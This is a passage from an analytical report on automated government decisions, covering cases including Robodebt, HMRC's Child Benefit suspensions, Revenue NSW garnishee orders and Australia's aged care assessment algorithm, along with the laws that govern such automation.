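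The matching did find some real overpayments. Of the 648,000 people in the class action, the Federal Court of Australia put about 202,000 in groups whose debts the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided. A discrepancy was a good reason to ask the person about it, but the department treated it as proof of an overpayment.

### Warnings and court cases

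In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act, because the Act required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a manager at Human Services had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

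In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017, newspapers were publishing many accounts of false debts, and one reported a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort but cited no statute or case. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, and it referred nobody to prosecutors, partly because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

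Most of the damage came after these warnings. Figures in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission show about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 930,000 afterwards. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department did not change its practice. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data "cannot, without more, support a conclusion" that someone had been overpaid (The Mandarin, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

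By then, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money. In June 2021, the court approved a further A$112 million for the people in the class action. It also declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied on averaging with no other evidence that the person's earnings were steady. Under that declaration, the man in the example could still owe money if the department had evidence of his regular wage.

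In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, published thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen. These led to a second claim, which alleged that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. The government settled that claim too. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved payments of up to A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to administer it and A$13.5 million in legal costs.

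About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily (2026), which puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. People can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. Payments to those who choose an assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

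The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its *Report* (2023) recommends that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts, so publishing the rules would probably have exposed the averaging sooner, but it would not have given the department anyone's fortnightly wages.

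Robodebt is strong evidence that exact law is not enough for safe delegation. The software applied a rule based on averages instead of the exact law, because the department did not have the facts the Act required and did not want to pay officials to collect them. This problem would not have arisen if the law had depended only on annual income.

### Child Benefit and the travel records

Britain made a related mistake in 2025. Child Benefit normally stops after a family has lived abroad for eight weeks (BBC News, *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*). HMRC had no reliable way to find families who had left without telling it, so it asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to check claimants against international travel records.

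The Home Office has the passenger details that airlines send before departure, but it does not collect border control data on people leaving the country, so its records include people who cancelled or missed their flight. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. At first HMRC used flight data alone, so a family who flew to France and came home by ferry appeared to have stayed there. Parents in Northern Ireland could fly out, return through Ireland and cross the land border with no record of their return. The Home Office had advised HMRC not to use the data on its own to decide where someone lived.

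HMRC followed that advice in a 2024 pilot. The Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants and identified those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked payroll records and dropped anyone who still seemed to have a job in Britain. Of the 4,183 cases HMRC investigated, including those dropped after the payroll check, 2,245 were ineligible and 1,938 were eligible.

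Those 1,938 families were about 1% of the sample but 46% of the cases investigated. Very few families move abroad without telling HMRC, so even a small error rate among the many who stay produces almost as many false matches as true ones. A record that is right for 99% of people can therefore be a poor basis for stopping payments.

For the national rollout in August 2025, HMRC removed the payroll check from the start of the process because the experienced staff were not available in time and managers thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some parents came under suspicion for absences that had ended before their child was born.

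HMRC stopped each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked for proof that they lived in Britain. Parents who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page form with 73 questions. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

The latest official count is in a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had found about 14,400 of these claimants eligible and about 9,300, or 39%, ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible. When HMRC later ran a simpler version of the payroll check, it restored 5,327 payments automatically. HMRC could therefore have avoided more than a fifth of the suspensions by using records it already held.

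The 39% figure is uncertain. To clear the backlog, HMRC let people confirm by phone that they were eligible, without sending documents, so some ineligible claimants may have kept their benefit. HMRC also ended the benefit of people who did not reply, some of whom may have been entitled to it. The number of ineligible claimants fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, while HMRC was reconsidering cases at the claimants' request.

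HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff had opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. If so, having a person involved did little to protect the families. An official who sees only a flight record has no more information about where a family lives than a program using the same record. In the pilot, staff could correct the travel data because they had a second, independent source.

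HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of noticing the problem, whereas Robodebt continued for almost three years after the first press reports. HMRC also backdated the payments it restored, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, so it had good reason to keep looking for families who had moved abroad.

It began again in March 2026, with the payroll check back in place and with ferry and train data added. Parents now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. Of about 650 cases closed by late July, almost half were ineligible, so the records still flag the wrong family about half the time. But a mistaken match now usually means a letter and some paperwork for the family, and their payments continue if they reply in time.

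### Pre-filled tax returns

Income tax shows that third-party records can work well. In many countries, employers and banks send their figures to the tax authority, which enters them on a draft return for the taxpayer to check and correct. The tax is on the year's income, and the employer reports the year's wages, so the record measures what the rule depends on. The A$26,000 that produced a false debt for the woman in the example would be the right figure for her tax return.

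Employers have little reason to misstate their workers' wages. Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment in which the Danish tax authority audited randomly chosen taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero for income that employers and banks had reported, but substantial for income that taxpayers reported themselves. A pre-filled return is therefore likely to be right for an employee with a bank account, but much less so for a self-employed plumber.

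This limits how many people the method can serve. In *Automatic Tax Filing* (2022), Goodman, Lim, Sacerdote and colleagues simulated pre-filled returns for the United States, using the records the government receives and each person's previous return. They estimated that the government could accurately fill in between 41% and 48% of returns. Errors were more common for people who had higher incomes, were married or had dependants, because their returns involve more facts that no employer or bank reports.

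An audit of randomly chosen returns would be a more reliable measure of accuracy than the share of taxpayers who correct their drafts. A low correction rate might mean that the data are good, but it might also mean that people do not read the form, or that they leave mistakes that save them money. An audit does not depend on taxpayers to report the errors.

Australia has since moved its benefits system closer to this model by changing both the records and the rule. Employers now send wage data to the tax office each time they pay their staff. Since December 2020, benefits law has counted wages when the employer pays them; before that, it counted them when the person earned them. Services Australia can therefore fill in part of a recipient's fortnightly report and ask them to check it before the agency calculates the payment. Counting wages by payday can cause the same problem the four British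 mothers had, unless the law also provides for wages that arrive early.

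## Sending routine cases to the machine and the rest to officials

A tax authority can have software finish an employee's assessment and pass a self-employed plumber's to an official. A gate is the set of tests that separates such cases, and agencies that automate millions of decisions usually have one.

### How the gate works

In the child benefit example, the software would first check that the agency has approved this type of claim for automation. It would then check that the agency holds every fact the rule requires, such as the boy's date of birth and address, and that these facts match other records. If the claim passed every check, the software would decide it and notify the mother. If it failed any of them, an official would take over.

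A routing rule can also pick out files with information the software cannot use. Finland's KEHA Centre, which supports the country's employment offices, automates statements on which benefit funds rely when deciding unemployment claims. If a jobseeker adds a statement of their own, an official has to read it, according to the KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024). The software may also refer a case to an official if the jobseeker's answers conflict with other records.

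Some systems limit which decisions software may make. Finnish Customs lets software accept customs declarations but, with minor exceptions, not refuse them. An official hears the customer before deciding whether to refuse a declaration. The software never imposes penalties. Officials can also decide the part of a case that requires judgement and leave the rest to the software.

Customs sends officials some cases that have passed every test, choosing them partly by risk and partly at random. Checks based on risk tend to find more errors per case than random checks, but they exaggerate how common errors are because the agency has picked cases that look suspicious. Random checks show how often the software is wrong.

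### Coverage and the error rate

A gate has two basic measures. Write N for all the cases, A for those the software decides, and E for the wrong decisions among those A:

coverage = A / N

error rate = E / A

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims for child benefit and 8,000 pass the gate and go to the software, so coverage is 80%. In 200 of those 8,000, the child lives abroad with a grandparent, so the benefit is not due, but nobody has recorded where the child lives. The software pays all 200, and its error rate is 200 / 8,000, or 2.5%.

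The agency could make its criteria for automatic decisions stricter, for example by sending the case of every family with more than one child to an official. Suppose this halves the number of automatic decisions, and that children living abroad are equally common in every group the agency can distinguish from its records.

| | Original gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided by software | 8,000 | 4,000 |
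| Coverage | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions by software | 200 | 100 |
| Error rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The stricter test sends officials the same proportion of good claims as bad ones, as would any other test based on the recorded facts. The software makes 100 fewer mistakes, but officials now decide those 100 claims and will make the same mistakes unless they ask the parents where the child lives.

A stricter test would lower the error rate if the errors were concentrated in a group the agency could identify, such as families with a foreign bank account. Otherwise the agency would need more information. It could add a question to the form about time spent abroad, although some parents would misread it or answer untruthfully.

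Random checks have the same limitation. If officials draw 400 of the 8,000 claims and phone the parents, they should find about ten children living abroad, though their estimate of the error rate would usually vary by chance between 1% and 4%. If they only reread the records, they will find none of these children and may report that the software makes no mistakes.

Comparing the software's error rate with the officials' is also misleading, because the gate sends officials the harder claims. If officials get 160 of the other 2,000 claims wrong, their error rate is 8%, more than three times the software's, but they might have done better than the software on the easy claims. A fair comparison would require giving officials a random share of the claims that pass the gate.

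### Where the law draws the line

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A country can make exceptions through a law that authorises the automation and includes safeguards. Finland did this in chapter 8b of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 May 2023.

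Under the Finnish Act, an agency may automate a case only if the case needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. The software must follow rules that people at the agency wrote in advance, which excludes systems that learn their own rules from past cases. Customs, the KEHA Centre and the transport and communications agency Traficom state that they do not use learning AI for these decisions. The Act also requires a route to review if the decision goes against a person.

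The condition about case-by-case consideration is looser than it sounds. The KEHA Centre explains that the government's notes on the bill cover cases where the answer follows directly from the law and the facts, and also cases where the law leaves a lot of room for interpretation but the agency has always decided cases with certain features in the same way. Consistent practice can therefore make an open-ended provision possible to write as fixed rules without changing its wording. The danger is that the practice may be mistaken, or that a new case may have a feature that would have made an official stop and think.

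Finland's chapter on automated decisions applies only when no official checks the decision. At PRH, the patent and registration office, software also drafts decisions that an officer checks and finalises, and these do not count as automated. An agency could therefore avoid the chapter's conditions by having an officer approve drafts in bulk, unless someone makes sure the officer checks each one.

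Germany's general rule is stricter. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, permits a fully automated decision only if another legal provision authorises it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether an open-ended condition applies. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework would have failed this test once officials had discretion over cancellations.

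German tax law lets a tax office automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Taxpayers can supply that reason by writing in a special field on the return. They can therefore flag exceptions that no record shows, but only if they realise that their situation is unusual. Tax offices must also select enough cases at random for officials to check in full.

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows an agency to make decisions through one official, through several officials together, or automatically. The Act doesn't specify which decisions are suitable for automation, so agencies have to work that out from other law.

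Norway has mostly legislated agency by agency. The law on its Labour and Welfare Administration bars automated decisions that rest on discretionary conditions, unless the outcome is beyond doubt. This resembles Hart's distinction between plain and unsettled cases. The Norwegian rule could let software decide the plain cases under a standard, while section 35a would leave even those to officials. But the agency needs a way to tell from the facts it has on file whether a case is beyond doubt.

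Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the choice on harm instead. Agencies rate each system from level I to level IV according to its effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and how long those effects last. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. A decision that could leave a family homeless would probably require a person even if the rule were exact, while a minor decision involving some judgement might not. Of these laws, the Canadian directive departs furthest from the codifiability claim, since it allows for an agency misreading an exact rule or having the wrong facts.

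### The EU AI Act and benefits

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The Act does not forbid automating these decisions, but it requires safeguards such as risk management, good data, record-keeping and human oversight.

These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities are already using by that date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes their design first.

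The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) classify an AI system as high-risk if it flags benefit applications for possible errors or fraud, even though an official then investigates, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A system that only indicates which office or person should assess an application is not high-risk. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice. Software that sends complicated files to a specialist may also delay them, and if it classifies a file as complicated because the applicant's answers look odd, it is close to flagging.

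Much existing automation will probably fall outside the Act, whose definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. The Finnish systems work that way. An agency could therefore run another scheme like Robodebt, which needed only division and subtraction, without meeting the requirements for high-risk AI.

### Systems that run at scale

Sweden has used automated decisions since the 1970s. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) surveyed 13 agencies, which made 148 million decisions in 2019, none of them using AI. Software alone made 121 million of these decisions, or about 82%. That was about 88% of the 137 million decisions that went through processes with automated decision-making.

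The auditors examined parental benefit, income tax for individuals, and learner's permits. People got decisions faster, and the administrative costs of all three fell, though the auditors could attribute the saving to automation only for parental benefit. Treatment had also become more equal, because every case went through the same automatic checks. The auditors suggested that the Transport Agency consider automating more decisions on learner's permits.

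They mostly criticised the work around the software. The agencies did too few manual checks on cases with a high risk of fraud or error, and when officials did check, they did not always treat similar cases alike. In some cases, no readable record showed how the software had reached its decision. The agencies also did little to check whether fully automated decisions were correct.

The audit is therefore good evidence that automation can be fast, cheap and consistent, but weaker evidence that it is accurate. The audit's summary gives no error rate. At this volume, even an error rate of 0.1% would mean 121,000 wrong decisions a year.

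Finnish Customs automates a larger share of its decisions. In 2024, software made about 13.4 million of its roughly 13.7 million decisions, or 98%. Customs declarations use standard fields, and most shipments are routine. In its account of the system, Customs describes its random checks but does not give an error rate.

The software almost always gives customers what they asked for, which protects them from being wrongly refused by a machine. But few of them then have reason to complain, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of accuracy. A trader who has paid too little duty, for example, will not appeal. Random checks are one of the few ways to find such errors, so their results would be worth publishing.

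A gate like this is harder to copy in a benefits agency. If software wrongly accepts a claim, the agency may later demand the money back from someone who has already spent it. Claimants also wait longer if an official has to consider every refusal, although a wrong refusal is likely to hurt them most.

Wider comparisons are less precise. *When Does Automation in Government Thrive or Flounder?* (Estevez, Janowski and Roseth, 2024), a book for the Inter-American Development Bank, compares 12 projects in Argentina, Chile, France, Norway, Paraguay, Singapore, Spain, Sweden and the European Union's institutions. The projects range from welfare to border control. The book groups the conditions for success under institutional readiness, staff capacity, changes to the work process, and cooperation across government. More specific conditions include good data management, simplifying a process before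 automating it, introducing the system in stages, and human review.

The conditions they list do not include how exact the law is. This does not refute the codifiability claim, since agencies may have chosen projects where the law was already fairly exact, and 12 cases are too few to rank the conditions. But it fits the Swedish findings, where the problems were mainly in checking and record-keeping.

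### Taking fines from bank accounts

Revenue NSW collects taxes, fines and other debts for the Australian state of New South Wales. It can issue a garnishee order if a person ignores at least three notices about a fine, and if restrictions on their driving licence or vehicle registration are unavailable or do not work. The order makes a third party, usually a bank, hand over the debtor's money. Revenue NSW does not warn the debtor beforehand.

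Staff originally issued these orders by hand. From about 2013 they sent the orders to banks electronically, and in 2016 the agency began using software to select the debtors. The program applied fixed rules to a database of unpaid fines, and every night the agency sent the major banks a file covering thousands of people. According to IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards*, the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to 1,517,748 in 2017–18. Fewer people will have lost money, because a bank could receive an order for someone who had no account there.

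The NSW Ombudsman began hearing from people whose accounts the orders had emptied, some of whom lived entirely on social security payments. According to the Ombudsman's case study of the system, *Annexure A* (2021), neither the Ombudsman nor the people affected knew at first that software was issuing the orders.

The legal problem came from the words "may" and "satisfied" in the Fines Act. The Commissioner of Fines Administration, or an authorised official, "may" make a garnishee order, but only if "satisfied" that the law permits enforcement against the person. Usually, the official must take some enforcement action but can choose between seizing property, registering a charge on land and issuing a garnishee order. They can also choose whether to send the order to a bank, an employer or someone else. In other cases, the official may decide to take no action.

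The software made these choices for everyone. Lawyers whom the NSW Ombudsman consulted concluded that the orders issued before March 2019 without an authorised official were unlawful, because no such official had considered whether the conditions were met or exercised the discretion. The Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) reached the same conclusion about the system's operation from January 2016 to March 2019.

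Revenue NSW had some tests for selecting cases, and in September 2018 it added a machine-learning model to identify and exclude vulnerable people. But none of these tests checked whether the law required someone to make a choice and sent the case to an official for that reason. In Germany, section 35a would have ruled out automating these orders. A Finnish agency would have had to show that the choice needed no case-by-case consideration, perhaps by pointing to an established practice of always going to the bank first.

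In March 2019, Revenue NSW added a staff approval step. The software ran its checks on a large batch of debtors and displayed the results as traffic lights, and if all the lights were green, a member of staff approved the whole batch. The agency believed that this removed any legal doubt. The NSW Ombudsman's lawyers disagreed, because they thought an official might lawfully consider many debtors at once, but not by relying only on a green light. The Ombudsman later found that the process was "wrong", a lesser finding than unlawful, until March 2022, because it did not give officials a clear and complete basis for their decisions or properly record those decisions.

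These findings were about who made the decisions and did not depend on whether the debtors owed the money. Robodebt demanded money from people who often owed nothing, whereas Revenue NSW was enforcing fines that people had left unpaid after several notices. Revenue NSW's system could therefore have rarely been wrong about whether people owed money, or how much, and still have lacked legal authority. Orders could also harm people who did owe the money, by taking what they needed for food. Revenue NSW now leaves a minimum amount in each account (A$587.50 in 2024).

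The agency could have discovered the problem earlier. The Ombudsman had suggested that it get expert legal advice, but when the Ombudsman's staff checked later, it had not asked anyone, including its own department's lawyers. It consulted the state's Solicitor General only after the Ombudsman opened a new investigation in 2023. The Solicitor General concluded that the version in place since May 2022 was lawful for fines, but saw a small risk if a debtor had written to the agency and nobody had considered the letter. The Ombudsman therefore recommended that the agency either have staff handle such cases manually or flag the letter for the official to read before approving the order. The KEHA Centre takes a similar precaution with jobseekers' statements.

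The NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW would adopt all the recommendations. But in October 2025 the state's Audit Office found that the agency had not revisited its risk assessments for the garnishee system since 2023, according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*. The Audit Office gave the agency a year to document how accurate it expects its automated tools to be.

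## Scoring care needs with a fixed formula

Revenue NSW got into legal trouble because its software made a choice that the Fines Act left to officials. A parliament can avoid this problem by removing the choice from the law. For example, the law can require officials to score a frail person's abilities and grant the budget a formula gives, rather than judge how much help the person needs. This makes the decision codifiable, even though nobody has found an exact rule for how much help people need.

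### From interview to budget

An assessor first asks what the person can do and gives each ability a number. A formula then combines the numbers. In the simplest kind, each number x has a weight w that reflects how much it matters:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Cut-offs sort the scores into classes, and everyone in a class gets the same budget.

Suppose an agency scores four abilities from 0 (no help needed) to 3 (full help needed), gives each a weight of 1, and pays for 12 hours of care a week if the total is 6 to 8 points. Arthur has severe arthritis and needs a carer to get him up in the morning and put him to bed at night. Beth has dementia. She walks well, but she lives alone and has twice left the gas on, so somebody needs to be with her for much of the day.

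| | Arthur | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Washing and dressing | 3 | 1 |
| Walking | 3 | 0 |
| Preparing meals | 1 | 3 |
| Memory | 0 | 3 |
| Total score | 7 | 7 |
| Weekly hours the class pays for | 12 | 12 |
| Weekly hours needed | 11 | 30 |

If the agency doubled the weight for memory, Beth would score 10 and move up a class, while Arthur would stay where he is. But a man with the same scores as Beth would also move up, even if his wife is at home all day. The agency could add a question about who else lives in the house, but it would need enough past cases to set the weight for each new question, and some circumstances are too rare for that. An experienced assessor would notice Beth's problem during the visit, but one assessor might give her 20 hours and another 35, while the formula gives the same hours to everyone with the same scores.

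The formula also changes what counts as an error. Twelve hours is the wrong award if the law bases Beth's hours on her needs, but it is accurate if the law bases them on the formula and her scores are right. A government can therefore make almost every decision accurate by definition without improving anyone's care. A fair test of such a system must also check whether the budget suits the person's needs, as a good clinician would judge them.

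### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

In 2021 a Royal Commission recommended that Australia replace its separate aged care programmes with a single programme and a single assessment process. Support at Home, the government's new home care programme, began on 1 November 2025. It has eight classes of ongoing support, with budgets from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year.

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is the digital questionnaire that determines a person's funding class. An assessor interviews the person and uses one or more of 11 clinical tests of things like mobility, memory and depression. The interview can take up to three hours if the person's needs are complex. One algorithm then sets the funding class and another sets the person's priority. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the tool's algorithm as rules-based.

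Assessors can also describe the person's situation in their own words. If Beth were a real applicant, the assessor could note that she had left the gas on. But officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the algorithm does not use these notes, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor uses them to write a support plan after the algorithm has fixed the budget.

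An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision but may not change the class. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, an official at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, said delegates check that assessors have filled in the tool properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said. A person therefore considers the applicant's circumstances, but nobody has the power to decide that the resulting budget is too small.

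### How the override disappeared

The department began work on prototypes in 2020. In 2022, assessors tested the tool on actors playing older people in a small trial overseen by Flinders University, where they could override the result. A national trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months.

The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data from the national trial. The review is among the papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). At the time, the department had not decided how far a person would keep the final say over funding, and Taylor Fry understood that this decision would depend on substantial testing of the model. The consultants mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding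 assessments. They thought it prudent to run the system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. Their remit did not include whether it would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

The trial data also had gaps. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, took each of the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because assessors use these tests only for people who meet certain criteria. The low numbers still leave less evidence about how much care such people need. Very few participants took the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important these tests were.

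Officials told the Senate hearing that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department issued a new edition of the assessment manual. It allowed assessors to use the override only to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. It barred them from using it to move anyone between classes of continuing home support.

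The minister, Sam Rae, defended this arrangement in March 2026. Rae argued that a qualified person still gathers the clinical information and that the automated part only applies rules that must be the same for everyone, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2026). Rae also said that claims that the override had been removed came from a "misunderstanding". The following month, Rae's department told the Senate that the government had removed the override.

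### Complaints, reviews and a bill

One complaint, raised by Scarr in *Senate Speech*, concerned a person with motor neurone disease who had asked for more support. Scarr also questioned why assessors could not override the tool. Assessors complained too. HelloCare quotes one, from a Facebook group for home care workers, who described adjusting the inputs to get clients a better result. This is only an anecdote, but a fixed formula makes such behaviour predictable, because an assessor who cannot change Beth's budget directly can still give her a higher score for washing. If many assessors did this, applicants with the same needs would get different budgets depending on who assessed them, and the recorded scores would become less useful for improving the algorithm.

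People can ask the department to review a decision. By the April hearing, it had registered about 800 requests and finalised 181, of which 24 (13%) had led to a different decision. Later figures from Aged Care Guide show a much higher rate of change. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so they changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. The share is 24% if one also counts the 215 requests that people withdrew and the 102 with no legal standing.

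None of these percentages is an error rate for the algorithm. Most applicants never ask for a review, and those who do are more likely to have a good case. Reviewers may also have changed some decisions because an assessor had entered wrong information, or for reasons unrelated to the funding class. At the April hearing, the department could not tell senators how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, a figure that would have helped show where it goes wrong.

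Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to let assessors change a result they judged inaccurate. According to HelloCare, the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. The Senate passed it, although the governing Labor party voted against it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported in July that Rae had promised a form of human oversight that the government would design itself. The bill then stalled after Labor moved to shut down debate, according to Aged Care Insite.

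### What the Ombudsman and the Senate found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on the tool, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result. The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they considered clinically inappropriate. The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and on auditing them.

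A system of written rules can therefore still be opaque to the people it affects. Anyone with the rules could work out why Beth got 12 hours, but the department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026, eleven months after the programme began. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce people's results.

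The Ombudsman's report establishes a failure of transparency and correction. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or estimate how many people had received a wrong one, so the tool may be giving most people suitable budgets or underfunding a large group of them.

The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has announced an independent review of how the system sets classes and priorities, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

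A month after the Ombudsman's report, the Senate Community Affairs References Committee came to a similar conclusion in the interim report of its *Support at Home Program* inquiry. The inquiry began on 4 November 2025, three days after the programme itself, and its broad remit included costs to older people and the effect on hospitals. According to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026), the interim report recommends that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review how much older people pay towards their care.

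Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee blamed flawed scoring for delays that pushed people into hospital or residential care too early. This charge is more serious than the Ombudsman's because it concerns the results themselves. But a parliamentary inquiry relies mostly on submissions and testimony, so it can show that such cases exist more easily than it can show how common they are. Yesil Science also rightly notes that an override would not fix the faults in the scoring.

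### The case for the formula

The department's main argument is that the old system was unfair. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs got very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors put about 20 to 25% of people approved for home care packages on level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Pugh also said some people had received more than they needed, and that A$4 billion had built up in unspent package funds.

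These figures suggest assessors disagreed but do not show by how much. Some jurisdictions may have had frailer applicants, or may have sent mainly the frailest people for assessment. Money can also go unspent because no carer is available. To measure disagreement directly, the department would have to send two assessors separately to the same people and compare their recommendations. The same experiment would be worth running on the new tool, because its results still depend on an assessor's scores. Officials said assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone, and an assessor who cannot watch someone walk may well score them differently from one who can.

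The department also says that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently. This is a serious argument for using a formula, because an assessor who meets only Beth will naturally want to give her more hours and won't see the people who have to wait longer as a result. A formula lets the government decide in advance how to divide the money, and voters can argue about that decision if the government publishes the formula. It is a weaker argument for banning all overrides, because the government could allow a limited number and set aside money for them.

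The department defends the tool by citing 22,000 trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Critics go further and say the department never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Aged Care Guide reports that this came out in another Senate hearing. The department's and critics' claims can both be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and gathered data for building an algorithm. It could not show what would happen once an algorithm set people's budgets and nobody could change them.

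A large number of assessments also does not show whether the budgets were right. The assessments record how people scored, but checking the classes would require comparing the budgets with independent clinical judgements or following people to see whether they got enough help. An expert critique in Aged Care Insite argues that no study has measured how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. It also warns that errors in the 11 tests compound. They can, especially if one wrong score decides whether the assessor uses another test, although some errors will cancel out when many scores are added. According to the critique, the algorithm may give people less than experts would. The independent review could settle this by comparing the two.

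### Arkansas and Idaho

American states adopted similar formulas earlier, and lawsuits exposed their faults. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid would get. From 2016, nurses still interviewed each person, but a formula then assigned the person to a group with a fixed number of hours. One woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

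The lawsuits revealed two mistakes in the software. The vendor had used a version of the formula that left out problems caused by diabetes. The program also mishandled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Nurses could not correct these results, and patients were unlikely to spot a coding error from a letter that listed only their new hours.

The state courts decided the case on other grounds. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the formula because the state had not properly told the public that the formula would replace the nurses' judgement. A trial judge made the order permanent in 2018. Like the Australian Ombudsman, the Arkansas courts could find fault with the system without deciding how many hours of care anyone should have had.

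In Idaho, a federal court examined whether the formula worked. The state used it to calculate yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities from an assessor's record of their needs. When some people's budgets fell sharply, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A class action on behalf of about 4,000 people followed.

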